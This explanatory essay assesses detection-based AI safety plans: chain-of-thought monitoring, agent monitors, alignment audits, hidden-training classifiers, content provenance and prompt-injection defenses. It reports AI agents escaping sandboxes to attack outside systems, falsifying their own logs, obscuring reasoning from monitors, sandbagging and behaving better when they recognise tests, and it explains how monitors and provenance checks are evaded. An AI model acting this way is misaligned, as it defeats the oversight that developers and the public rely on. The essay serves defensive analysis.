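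It is hard to establish that a model's chain of thought (CoT) is monitorable if the model might behave differently in tests. In a monitorability test, a CoT monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI told the model to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. A model trying to mislead its developer could therefore distort the test results. An incriminating CoT is still a good reason to investigate, but a clean one from a capable model is much weaker evidence of good behavior.

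### What the developer controls

Unlike a teacher checking essays or a company screening requests, a developer monitoring a CoT also builds the model that might evade the monitor. The developer chooses the architecture, which affects how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and decides whether training rewards or penalizes what appears in the CoT. The developer can also filter documents about monitoring out of the training data, accept longer reasoning, or withhold a model that has become too hard to monitor. A deployed model may still change what it writes once it has information about a monitor, as Astra did, but the developer can then retrain it.

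These choices can mean giving up the financial savings of shorter reasoning or performance gains like those recurrent depth reportedly gave Astra. A company that gives up such advantages may fall behind one that doesn't, which is why several OpenAI researchers called for a shared commitment among developers. OpenAI itself promises in the system card not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not name the limit.

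According to TNW, OpenAI and other companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on their evaluations by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can check the company's assessment.

Even if developers agreed to avoid recurrent depth, or to keep monitors' verdicts out of training, better pretraining would still make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. Unless training for monitorability can offset this effect, a developer could avoid it only by limiting how well its models predict text.

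## Safety plans that depend on detection

Companies and governments already rely on all these kinds of detectors. Some of their plans state that they would fail if evasion outpaced detection, while in others this dependence is implicit. The table compares five of these plans.

| Plan | What somebody must detect | Who evades | Cost of one miss | Does the plan state the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
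| Laws that require marks on AI output | AI-made text, images, audio and video | People who remove marks or use models that leave none | Usually small | Partly |
| Releasing dangerous capabilities behind misuse classifiers | Requests for forbidden help | Attackers with jailbreaks | Possibly many deaths | In technical papers more than in public statements |
| Monitoring a developer's own agents | Agents that break rules or sabotage work | The agents | Anything from a nuisance to stolen model weights | Yes |
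| Alignment audits and risk reports | Hidden goals or abilities | The model under test | Wide use of a model that nobody should trust | Yes |
| Limits on AI training | Hidden training runs | A company or a state | A forbidden model that its owner can copy | Often not |

### Marks required by law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form so that it is "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That wording allows for the possibility that a mark may not survive, but the Act sets no detection rate for companies to reach. The Act set this duty to start on August 2, 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 giving systems already on the market six more months. A voluntary code of practice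 supplies the technical detail. Under its first draft, from December 2025, companies would combine several kinds of marks because no single kind was good enough.

China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. They also ban maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so, which discourages evasion.

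The Chinese rules also give online platforms a role in detection. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI output.

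For that last group, the platform needs an ordinary AI detector, which will produce some false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform with 100 million human-made posts a day would mislabel 100,000 of them. The word "suspected" limits the harm to those users, but it also makes the label easy to ignore.

Neither set of rules has to detect a high share of AI content to be useful, because most people who post it have little reason to hide its origin. The rules are much weaker against someone who wants to deceive, since paraphrasing removes most text watermarks and some models don't add them. Labels could even help such a person, because viewers who are used to seeing them on AI images may take an unlabeled fake for a genuine photograph. A convincing fake posted shortly before an election could do a lot of damage that labeling it a week later cannot undo.

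### Dangerous capabilities behind a classifier

Anthropic's technical papers report how often its misuse classifiers fail under attack, but public statements about such safeguards tend to focus on what they catch. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a critic of the company. Amodei defended Anthropic's record partly by citing its strong biological safeguards, and wrote that the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons".

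Blocked attempts are good evidence that the threat is real, but they are little help in estimating the classifier's true positive rate, because nobody can count the attempts it missed.

A company could estimate that number with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a classifier finds 40 serious attempts in a month, a separate review of whole accounts finds 30, and 20 attempts appear on both lists. The classifier found 20 of the review's 30 attempts, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all attempts, there were about 60. The two methods together found 50, so about 10 escaped both. The estimate is too low if the same disguises fool both methods, which is likely when attackers are skilled. Even so, it would be more informative than a count of blocked attempts.

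### Developers watching their own agents

AI companies run many agents on their own research and code, and staff can't review everything these agents do. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for these agents, and developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls chain-of-thought monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy". A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that agents might learn to obscure their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring them. This would make monitoring less reliable, and evaluations "could overestimate a system's alignment or safety".

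OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of internal monitoring:

- Layer 0 consists of probes that read the agents' activations.
- Layer 1 is a model that acts as a reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

People then respond to what the layers find. In a system where each layer passes on only suspicious cases, like Anthropic's misuse classifiers, every layer can miss some bad ones. If a bad case has to pass through all four layers to reach a person, and the layers catch 90%, 95%, 95% and 95% of the bad cases they receive, people see only 77% of the bad cases. A case that the first layer misses never gets a closer look, which matters for sandbagging because the first layer of OpenAI's system caught almost none of it in the company's own test.

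OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red teams attack it, and audits current traffic. The company also considers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade, which is the feedback premise from the developer's side. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

A detector helps only if it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate about its own product after the fact, so it may overstate how well the system would have worked. If the estimate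 is roughly right, the problem was a gap in monitoring coverage rather than an inability to detect what the agents were doing.

Coverage is the first of six claims that monika_j and Hobbhahn think outside evaluators should test at each developer. The evaluators would check whether the monitors cover everywhere the company uses agents internally, would notice an agent operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy.

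Investigators also need reliable records after an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had tried to falsify their own records and succeeded, in small ways, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. Henry adds that nobody appears to have examined the model's internal activity, and that the investigators could not question the model afterward.

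Anthropic initially missed an incident in its own records. Its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked.

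Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four known cases is a weak test, though, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

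Outsiders sometimes find an incident before the company does. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) write in *Suspicious Minds* that independent researchers recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems. A company that discovers an incident months late can still learn from it and can often repair the damage, but it has no such second chance if an agent has copied the company's model to a computer elsewhere.

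### What an audit can rule out

Before a model is released, alignment audits check whether it is hiding goals or abilities. Developers then use the results in risk reports to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Claim 1 in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat the oversight that Anthropic uses to judge and control them. Much of the later argument depends on this claim. Anthropic infers that severe misalignment is unlikely because it has seen no signs of it, and this inference works only if a misaligned model could not have hidden the signs. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

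Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop a misaligned model from causing harm that is still reversible. A model that tried to cause such harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where a monitor could see them, and the company would need to catch only one. Even a poor detector can be adequate under these conditions. If monitors cover half of an agent's actions and catch one in five of the harmful actions they see, each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery. The chance of catching at least one is then 41% after 5 attempts and 88% after 20.

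The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. But a monitor that misses one kind of sabotage the first time will probably miss it the twentieth time too. Repetition also gives no protection when the first success is irreversible, and Anthropic covers irreversible threats in a separate claim. It makes another exception for widespread sandbagging, where a model does safety research slightly worse than it could and no single action looks wrong.

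METR (2026), an outside reviewer of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, mainly questioned whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to find a problem. Its concern was that a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere.

The public has little means of settling such disagreements. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe which evidence was missing.

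### Hidden training runs

Some proposals would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a related rule that required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A government enforcing a limit would have to recognize training runs itself, because it could not rely on developers to report them.

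Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, write that many proposals "implicitly rely" on the ability to detect training. One example is a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors would need to tell the two apart on the same chips.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could recognize training from the physical readings that AI chips continuously report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, recording nine of these readings once a second without access to the model or its data, and trained the classifier on them. On undisguised work, it had a true positive rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.1%.

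They then simulated an arms race over five rounds, each time designing new ways to disguise training, testing them, and retraining the classifier. They ended up with 20 families of evasion strategies. To measure how well the classifier detected unfamiliar strategies, they left each family out of the training data in turn and tested on it. The ranges in the table cover the different strategies within a round.

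| Round | Caught by the previous round's classifier | Caught after retraining, with the tested strategy held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Average accuracy on held-out families was 95.2% without the fifth round and 92.2% with it. After training on a strategy, the classifier caught every run that used it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favors the defender, contrary to what the pessimists would expect.

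But the held-out figures may be too optimistic about a really new kind of disguise, because the retrained classifier had usually seen other strategies from the same round that shared some of the same tricks. A regulator facing such a disguise would be closer to the situation in the middle column, where some strategies escaped most of the time.

The defender's best advantage is that training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. A disguise can spread out or reduce this extra work but not remove it, and doing so takes the evader more time and equipment. The premise that evasion is low-cost clearly fails here. Rahman and Tajdari think the cost would make evasion uneconomic for the largest models, but their experiments used at most eight chips at once, and a state that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept the cost.

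Reinforcement learning makes the physical difference between training and inference less clear. A reinforcement learning run spends much of its time generating answers, which is the same work as inference, and only part of it updating the model. As reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' computing, a rule that permits inference but limits training becomes harder to enforce.

False alarms would also take up inspectors' time. If one chip in 1,000 were secretly training a model and the rest were doing something else, only about 3% of the flagged chips would be real cases at the error rates above. Inspectors could do much better by combining readings from many chips over weeks, because a large training run uses thousands of chips for a long time. They would also have to compare the flags with what the operator had declared, because the classifier detects training but not whether it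 is allowed.

If the regulator stores the readings, it can run an improved classifier on them later, when the evader can no longer change them. A late discovery could still lead to penalties, but it might not lead to the model's removal, because the owner could have copied it in the meantime.

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company usually can't change what the company measures, but someone who owns the chips could feed the inspectors false readings unless the hardware prevents it. The classifier also covers only the chips the regulator knows about.

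### How well anyone knows the detection rates

Every safety estimate in these plans includes a detection rate. Most of these rates come from testing monitors on artificial examples, because developers rarely have real examples of an agent doing serious harm. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the attacks.

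That range matters a great deal in practice. If agents made 100 harmful attempts and any one miss was enough for disaster, a monitor that missed 0.2% of attempts would let at least one through about 18% of the time, and a monitor that missed 23% would almost certainly let one through. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

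Older research on image classifiers shows how much test results can overstate a detector's performance. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. By 2017 researchers had proposed many detectors for such images and reported good results. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors and defeated them all with attacks designed for them. The original tests had mostly used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Some of the detectors had also worked well on simple images of handwritten digits but much less well on color photographs.

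By that standard, the study of hidden training is a relatively strong test, because the evaders adapted to each new classifier and in the end had access to the classifier's internals. But the same two researchers designed both the classifiers and the evasion, and a government with a large budget might find strategies they did not think of. The researchers have invited others to look for such strategies.

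Alignment tests are also difficult because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Henry, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the model never behaved harmfully in 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior, but that its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. Taken at face value, no failures in 100 trials suggests a true failure rate below about 3%.

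Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's activations to make it less aware of being in a test. Some alterations brought the harmful behavior back in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most produced it in 0% to 5%. Random alterations had no such effect, so the change probably came from the reduced awareness. The altered model still did no worse than its predecessor, which behaved harmfully in about 11% of cases. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that the model wasn't scheming. Even if that is right, the ordinary test underestimated how often the model would behave harmfully when it believed a situation was real.

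OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats models' ability to recognize tests as part of the question of whether results hold outside them. The company supplements fixed tests with simulated deployments, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and internal use. Monitoring real use avoids some of the artificiality of tests, but it cannot show how many problems the monitors miss.

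### When limited ability is the main safeguard

Uncertain detection rates matter less if the model could not do great harm even undetected. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

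METR's review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was checking the text. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version of the report.

A model's limited ability is a good safeguard while it lasts because it still works after a detector has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model which tries to cause a catastrophe has the skill to succeed 1% of the time, and that its monitor misses 23% of successful attacks, the worst figure in AISI's test. About 0.23% of attempts then succeed without anyone noticing in time. If a later model has the skill to succeed half the time, keeping the risk the same requires a monitor that misses no more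 than 0.46% of successful attacks, which is 50 times better. But Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

The argument from limited ability also depends partly on detection, because developers use tests to establish a model's limits. OpenAI, for one, doubts that it could reliably catch a model that sandbagged on those tests.

The margin already shows signs of shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the same report, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

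A plan that relies on models' limited ability therefore needs a rule for what to do when that ability is no longer limited. Mowshowitz summarizes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's scaling policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That defense has some force, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But without such a commitment, nothing in the plan obliges the company to act when limited ability, its strongest argument for safety, no longer holds.

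OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for an earlier checkpoint. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI does not expect to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power soon, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

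## Proving where content came from

A detector has to pick out fakes from genuine material. With provenance, people who want others to believe a photo, recording or text instead supply proof of where it came from. Content without that proof is unproven, not necessarily fake. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call for "certifying reality itself" and expect attention to move from spotting AI content to confirming what is real. The Japanese news site ITmedia describes the same shift, using Ukraine's wartime public broadcaster as its example.

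The proof is usually a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. Making an AI image look exactly like a news agency's photo does not help a forger produce the agency's signature. The forger has to steal a key, trick a device into signing, or get people to believe unsigned content.

### How a signed record works

The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. For a news photo, it works like this:

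1. The camera lists facts about the photo, such as the time, the place and the device. It also calculates a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever anything in the photo changes.
2. The camera signs the list and the hash with its private key. It attaches them to the file with a certificate, which states whose key it is.
3. An editor crops the photo in a program that supports the standard. On export, the program checks the camera's record, copies it into a new one, adds the crop and a new hash, and signs the result with its own key.
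4. A viewer's program checks the newest signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recalculates the hash to see whether it still matches the file.

The edited file usually doesn't contain the original photo, so the viewer can't repeat the check on it. As C2PA explains, the viewer relies instead on the editing program's check, which is part of the new record. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the next program to sign the file implicitly vouches for the crop.

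A valid signature shows who signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the scene is what it appears to be. A camera signs a photo of a staged protest the same way it signs a photo of a real one, and anyone can post a genuine photo with a false caption. C2PA says that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true, so viewers still have to decide how much they trust the signer.

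Even an accurate record can mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image, but if a platform shows only a label such as "AI-modified", viewers may dismiss a photo of something that really happened. Young and colleagues suggest showing the original alongside the edited version and marking the area that changed.

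### Records that go missing

Platforms often remove the records or ignore them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a signed record, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, and they had to open the description to find out.

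The news site Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025, posting 516 AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. This time, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images.

Some of these failures come from incompatible marks. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta used a different kind of metadata. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. Nobody in these tests was trying to hide anything, so better cooperation between companies could fix much of the problem. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep such records where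 technically feasible.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that ordinary steps such as recompressing an image or converting its format also break the match with the hash, even if the picture looks the same. An invisible watermark can serve as a backup by pointing to a stored copy of the record. But Young and colleagues would show the public a confident result only if the hash also matches exactly. They worked through 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and image fingerprints, and only 20 met that standard. A watermark can therefore recover the history of a recompressed photo, but it doesn't prove that nobody changed anything else in it.

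The harm from a missing record depends on what the record was for. Someone passing off an AI video as real benefits when a platform removes the record, and may also remove it themselves. A photographer trying to prove that a photo is genuine loses the proof on that platform, but can keep the original file and show it to an editor or a court. Signed records should therefore work best when both the sender and the recipient want to preserve them. Poynter reports that news and human rights investigators have begun testing such methods on evidence of war crimes.

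### Cameras that sign fakes

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025, and confirmed a flaw in the feature on September 4. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and announced it would withdraw every certificate it had issued.

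The pug picture should have failed any check once its certificate was withdrawn, but the available checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates unless the user told them to. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found that Adobe's tool still reported a signature from the exploited camera as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been withdrawn.

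The standard makes this check optional to protect privacy, since an online query can reveal which certificate a viewer is looking up. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of withdrawn certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids them.

Their analysis, which they call the first comprehensive independent one, found further weaknesses. An attacker could replace the timestamp on a signed image without detection. An attacker could also change the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the standard lets signers leave parts of a file unprotected. One image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a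 trusted timestamp lets people keep checking a signature indefinitely, but the timestamp is optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right when nothing else supports the signature. But most of the flaws have known remedies, and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of them. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

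None of these failures involved breaking the cryptography. Defenders can also discredit fakes already in circulation by withdrawing a certificate, provided that the tools check for withdrawn certificates. However, this also harms honest users. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on photos they had already taken were no longer valid as proof.

A camera's owner has plenty of time to attack it in private. Young and colleagues therefore think ordinary offline devices cannot support high confidence about where content came from, and that cameras need protected hardware that even the owner cannot alter. Phones are relatively easy to secure this way, but personal computers are very hard to secure because the owner can modify almost any program on them.

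Apple took the hardware approach in September 2026. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) describes an optional mode in which the sensor signs the pixels at capture. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a fixed reference image, which the company likens to a digital negative. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA records start too late, after capture, and that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed.

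Developers quickly objected that someone could photograph a screen, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports. The signature on such a photo would be correct, since a real sensor captured real light. Somebody would still have to detect whether the photo shows a scene or a display, though this is a narrower problem than recognizing every kind of AI image.

### Text and the writing process

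Signing works poorly for text. Young and colleagues note that C2PA records work only in files that can hold them, such as PDFs and Office documents, so a paragraph loses its record when someone pastes it into an email. A signature on a document also can't show who composed the words, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer.

An AI company could instead log everything its models write and search the log when someone submits a text. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defense against paraphrasing, since a search for answers with a similar meaning can still find one that has been reworded. The Hoover Institution quotes Eric Mitchell, who developed DetectGPT and later joined OpenAI, as saying it is "way easier" to tell whether text came from a particular model by monitoring the point of access.

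A log gets harder to search accurately as it grows. Suppose a human-written essay has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of resembling each stored answer closely enough to count as a match. With 10 million answers in the log, about 1% of human essays would match at least one. With a billion answers, about 63% would. To avoid these false matches, the company would have to require a closer resemblance, and more paraphrased answers would escape detection. The log also covers only one company's models, and nobody keeps such a log for a model that people run on their own computers.

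The privacy risk is considerable. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and marriages, and the company would have to keep the answers, or something derived from them, for as long as it wanted to recognize them. Someone who has obtained a confidential document could also search the log to find out whether its author used a chatbot. Restricting who can search would reduce this second risk, but the log could still leak.

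A match in the log also doesn't show who wrote a text and in what circumstances, which is what a teacher most wants to know. Schnell calls establishing this certification, and distinguishes it from classification and attribution. A detector such as Pangram classifies a text by judging whether it reads more like human or machine writing. Attribution traces a text to its source, and a log match is evidence of that source because it connects the text to one model. Certification needs evidence about the person, which Schnell suggests collecting while the work is in progress, through drafts, notes, records of sources, supervised writing and oral explanation.

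Drafts are easy to collect as evidence of authorship, but a student can copy out an AI's essay gradually or ask the AI for rough versions too. If drafts became the standard proof, teachers would soon have to tell real ones from fakes. Supervised writing is much harder to fake, since the student would have to consult an AI without the supervisor noticing. This shows what the student can write under supervision, but it doesn't show who wrote an earlier essay at home.

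Schnell uses total variation distance (TV) to explain why questioning the author has an advantage over analyzing the finished text. A detector can use only the differences already in the text, while an examiner can ask questions that make the differences larger, choosing each question based on the previous answer. Suppose the TV between essays by students who understand their argument and essays by students who don't is 0.1. With equal numbers of each, even the best detector would be wrong 45% of the time. If a conversation raised the TV to 0.8, the best possible error rate would fall to 10%.

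However, a conversation mainly tests understanding. A student may understand an essay that an AI wrote, and an honest student may do badly because of nerves or limited fluency. Talking to 100 students for ten minutes each also takes almost 17 hours. Questioning is practical for a thesis or an essay that has already raised suspicion, but hardly for weekly homework.

Schnell's own paper shows that a record of the writing process can include details a detector could not recover from the final text. Schnell discloses that GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and literature and wrote parts of early drafts, and that he then rewrote most sections and corrected errors. Readers have only his word for this.

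### What proof costs the people who need it

A record that helps viewers trust a photo can also help someone identify the photographer. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she enters her name, email address and country during installation. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the record attached to the footage might reveal who she is.

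C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's name, and programs can remove some details before publication. Microsoft has released a prototype for hiding the signer's identity while still letting people check the signature. Apple says its design avoids tying photos to a public identity, but developers pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

Many people can't sign their photos. Nikon's service requires registration and may be unavailable in some countries, and Apple offers its new mode only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Someone who films police violence on an old phone can't sign the footage. Young and colleagues warn that the most secure services need an internet connection, which people in high-risk situations may not have or may not want to use.

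This exclusion matters more as signing spreads. Suppose half of a set of disputed photos are genuine, and one fake in 1,000 carries a signature that viewers accept.

| Share of genuine photos with a signature | Chance that a signed photo is genuine | Chance that an unsigned photo is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 47% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9% |

A missing signature means almost nothing when few people sign their photos, but once most people do, viewers have good reason to doubt unsigned ones, including genuine photos from old phones that can't sign. A government accused of abuses could also dismiss genuine footage because it is unsigned. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without its credentials.

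### Lies and harmful requests with a known origin

Provenance helps when the origin of content is in doubt, but a developer testing a model for deception already knows where the output came from. If the model denies having a hidden goal, a signature can prove that the model wrote the denial, but not that the denial is true.

Similarly, proof of who sent a harmful request doesn't reveal what the sender will do with the answer. A company might still use identity to decide whom to answer, accepting a verified virologist's questions and refusing the same questions from an anonymous account. But it would be relying on a judgment about the person, which fails if the virologist means harm or somebody steals the account.

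Signed records could be more useful for investigating incidents. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of their own records during the Hugging Face incident. If a system outside the agents' control had signed each entry as it was written, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed it later. They would still have had to read the entries and recognize which actions were harmful.

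## Guarantees built into the system

A guarantee by design limits what a system can do, whether or not anyone recognizes the bad case. A signed log doesn't provide this, because it can show what an agent did but can't prevent it. A daily withdrawal limit on a bank card does. If the limit is $500, a thief with the card and the PIN can't take out more than that in a day, even if the bank never notices the theft. The limit also blocks an owner who needs $600, and it doesn't help against a thief who is content with $500.

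### Prompt injection

AI agents read emails, web pages and files for their users. A language model takes in both this material and the user's instructions as text, and may confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a report. If an attacker has slipped a request for the user's passwords into the notes, an unprotected agent might send those too.

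Some defenses try to detect the planted instructions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes one such detector, PIGuard. Its developers also released a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, to measure how often a detector flags innocent text. Other defenses train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in the wrong place. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), this training makes a model more resilient, but attackers who adapt can still get through, even if they see only the model's outputs.

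CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does not try to recognize injections at all. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter. For Bob's report, it would work like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program: get Bob's address from the notes, then send the report there. This model never sees the notes.
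2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address. It cannot change the plan.
3. The interpreter runs the plan. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it, much as a signed record travels with a photo.
4. Before the agent uses a tool, such as email, the interpreter applies a policy. This is a small program that checks the action and the tags, then allows or denies the action.

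The line about passwords now has no effect, because the plan has no step for sending passwords and nothing in the notes can add one. Making the line look innocent doesn't help an attacker, since the system treats everything in the notes as untrusted. The theorem about filters weaker than the model doesn't apply, because CaMeL doesn't depend on a filter to find the hidden instruction.

An attacker could instead replace Bob's address in the notes with another. The agent would then follow the right plan with the wrong data, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls a data-flow injection. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to prevent this. If the report's tag allows only Bob and the user to read it, the policy stops the agent from sending it to anyone else. But somebody has to set the tag and write the policy correctly. If the tag allows anyone in the company to read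 the report, an attacker inside the company can still redirect it.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared defenses on an agent built from a small Llama model. One family of prompt injections leaked a secret in 21.2% of cases with no defense and in 32.5% with SecAlign, a leading training-based defense. CaMeL prevented these leaks by keeping the secret from the part of the system that read the attacker's text.

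### What CaMeL gives up

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that outside text cannot derail a task as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps the agent takes. Many useful tasks do not meet this condition. An agent cannot plan how to "do what my landlord's email asks" without reading the email, and an agent that operates a computer often has to look at the screen before it knows what to click. The user then has to give up the task, approve each step by hand, or weaken the separation that provides the protection.

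*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems right for tasks that fail because of a poor plan. Better planning will help much less when the right next step depends on what an email contains.

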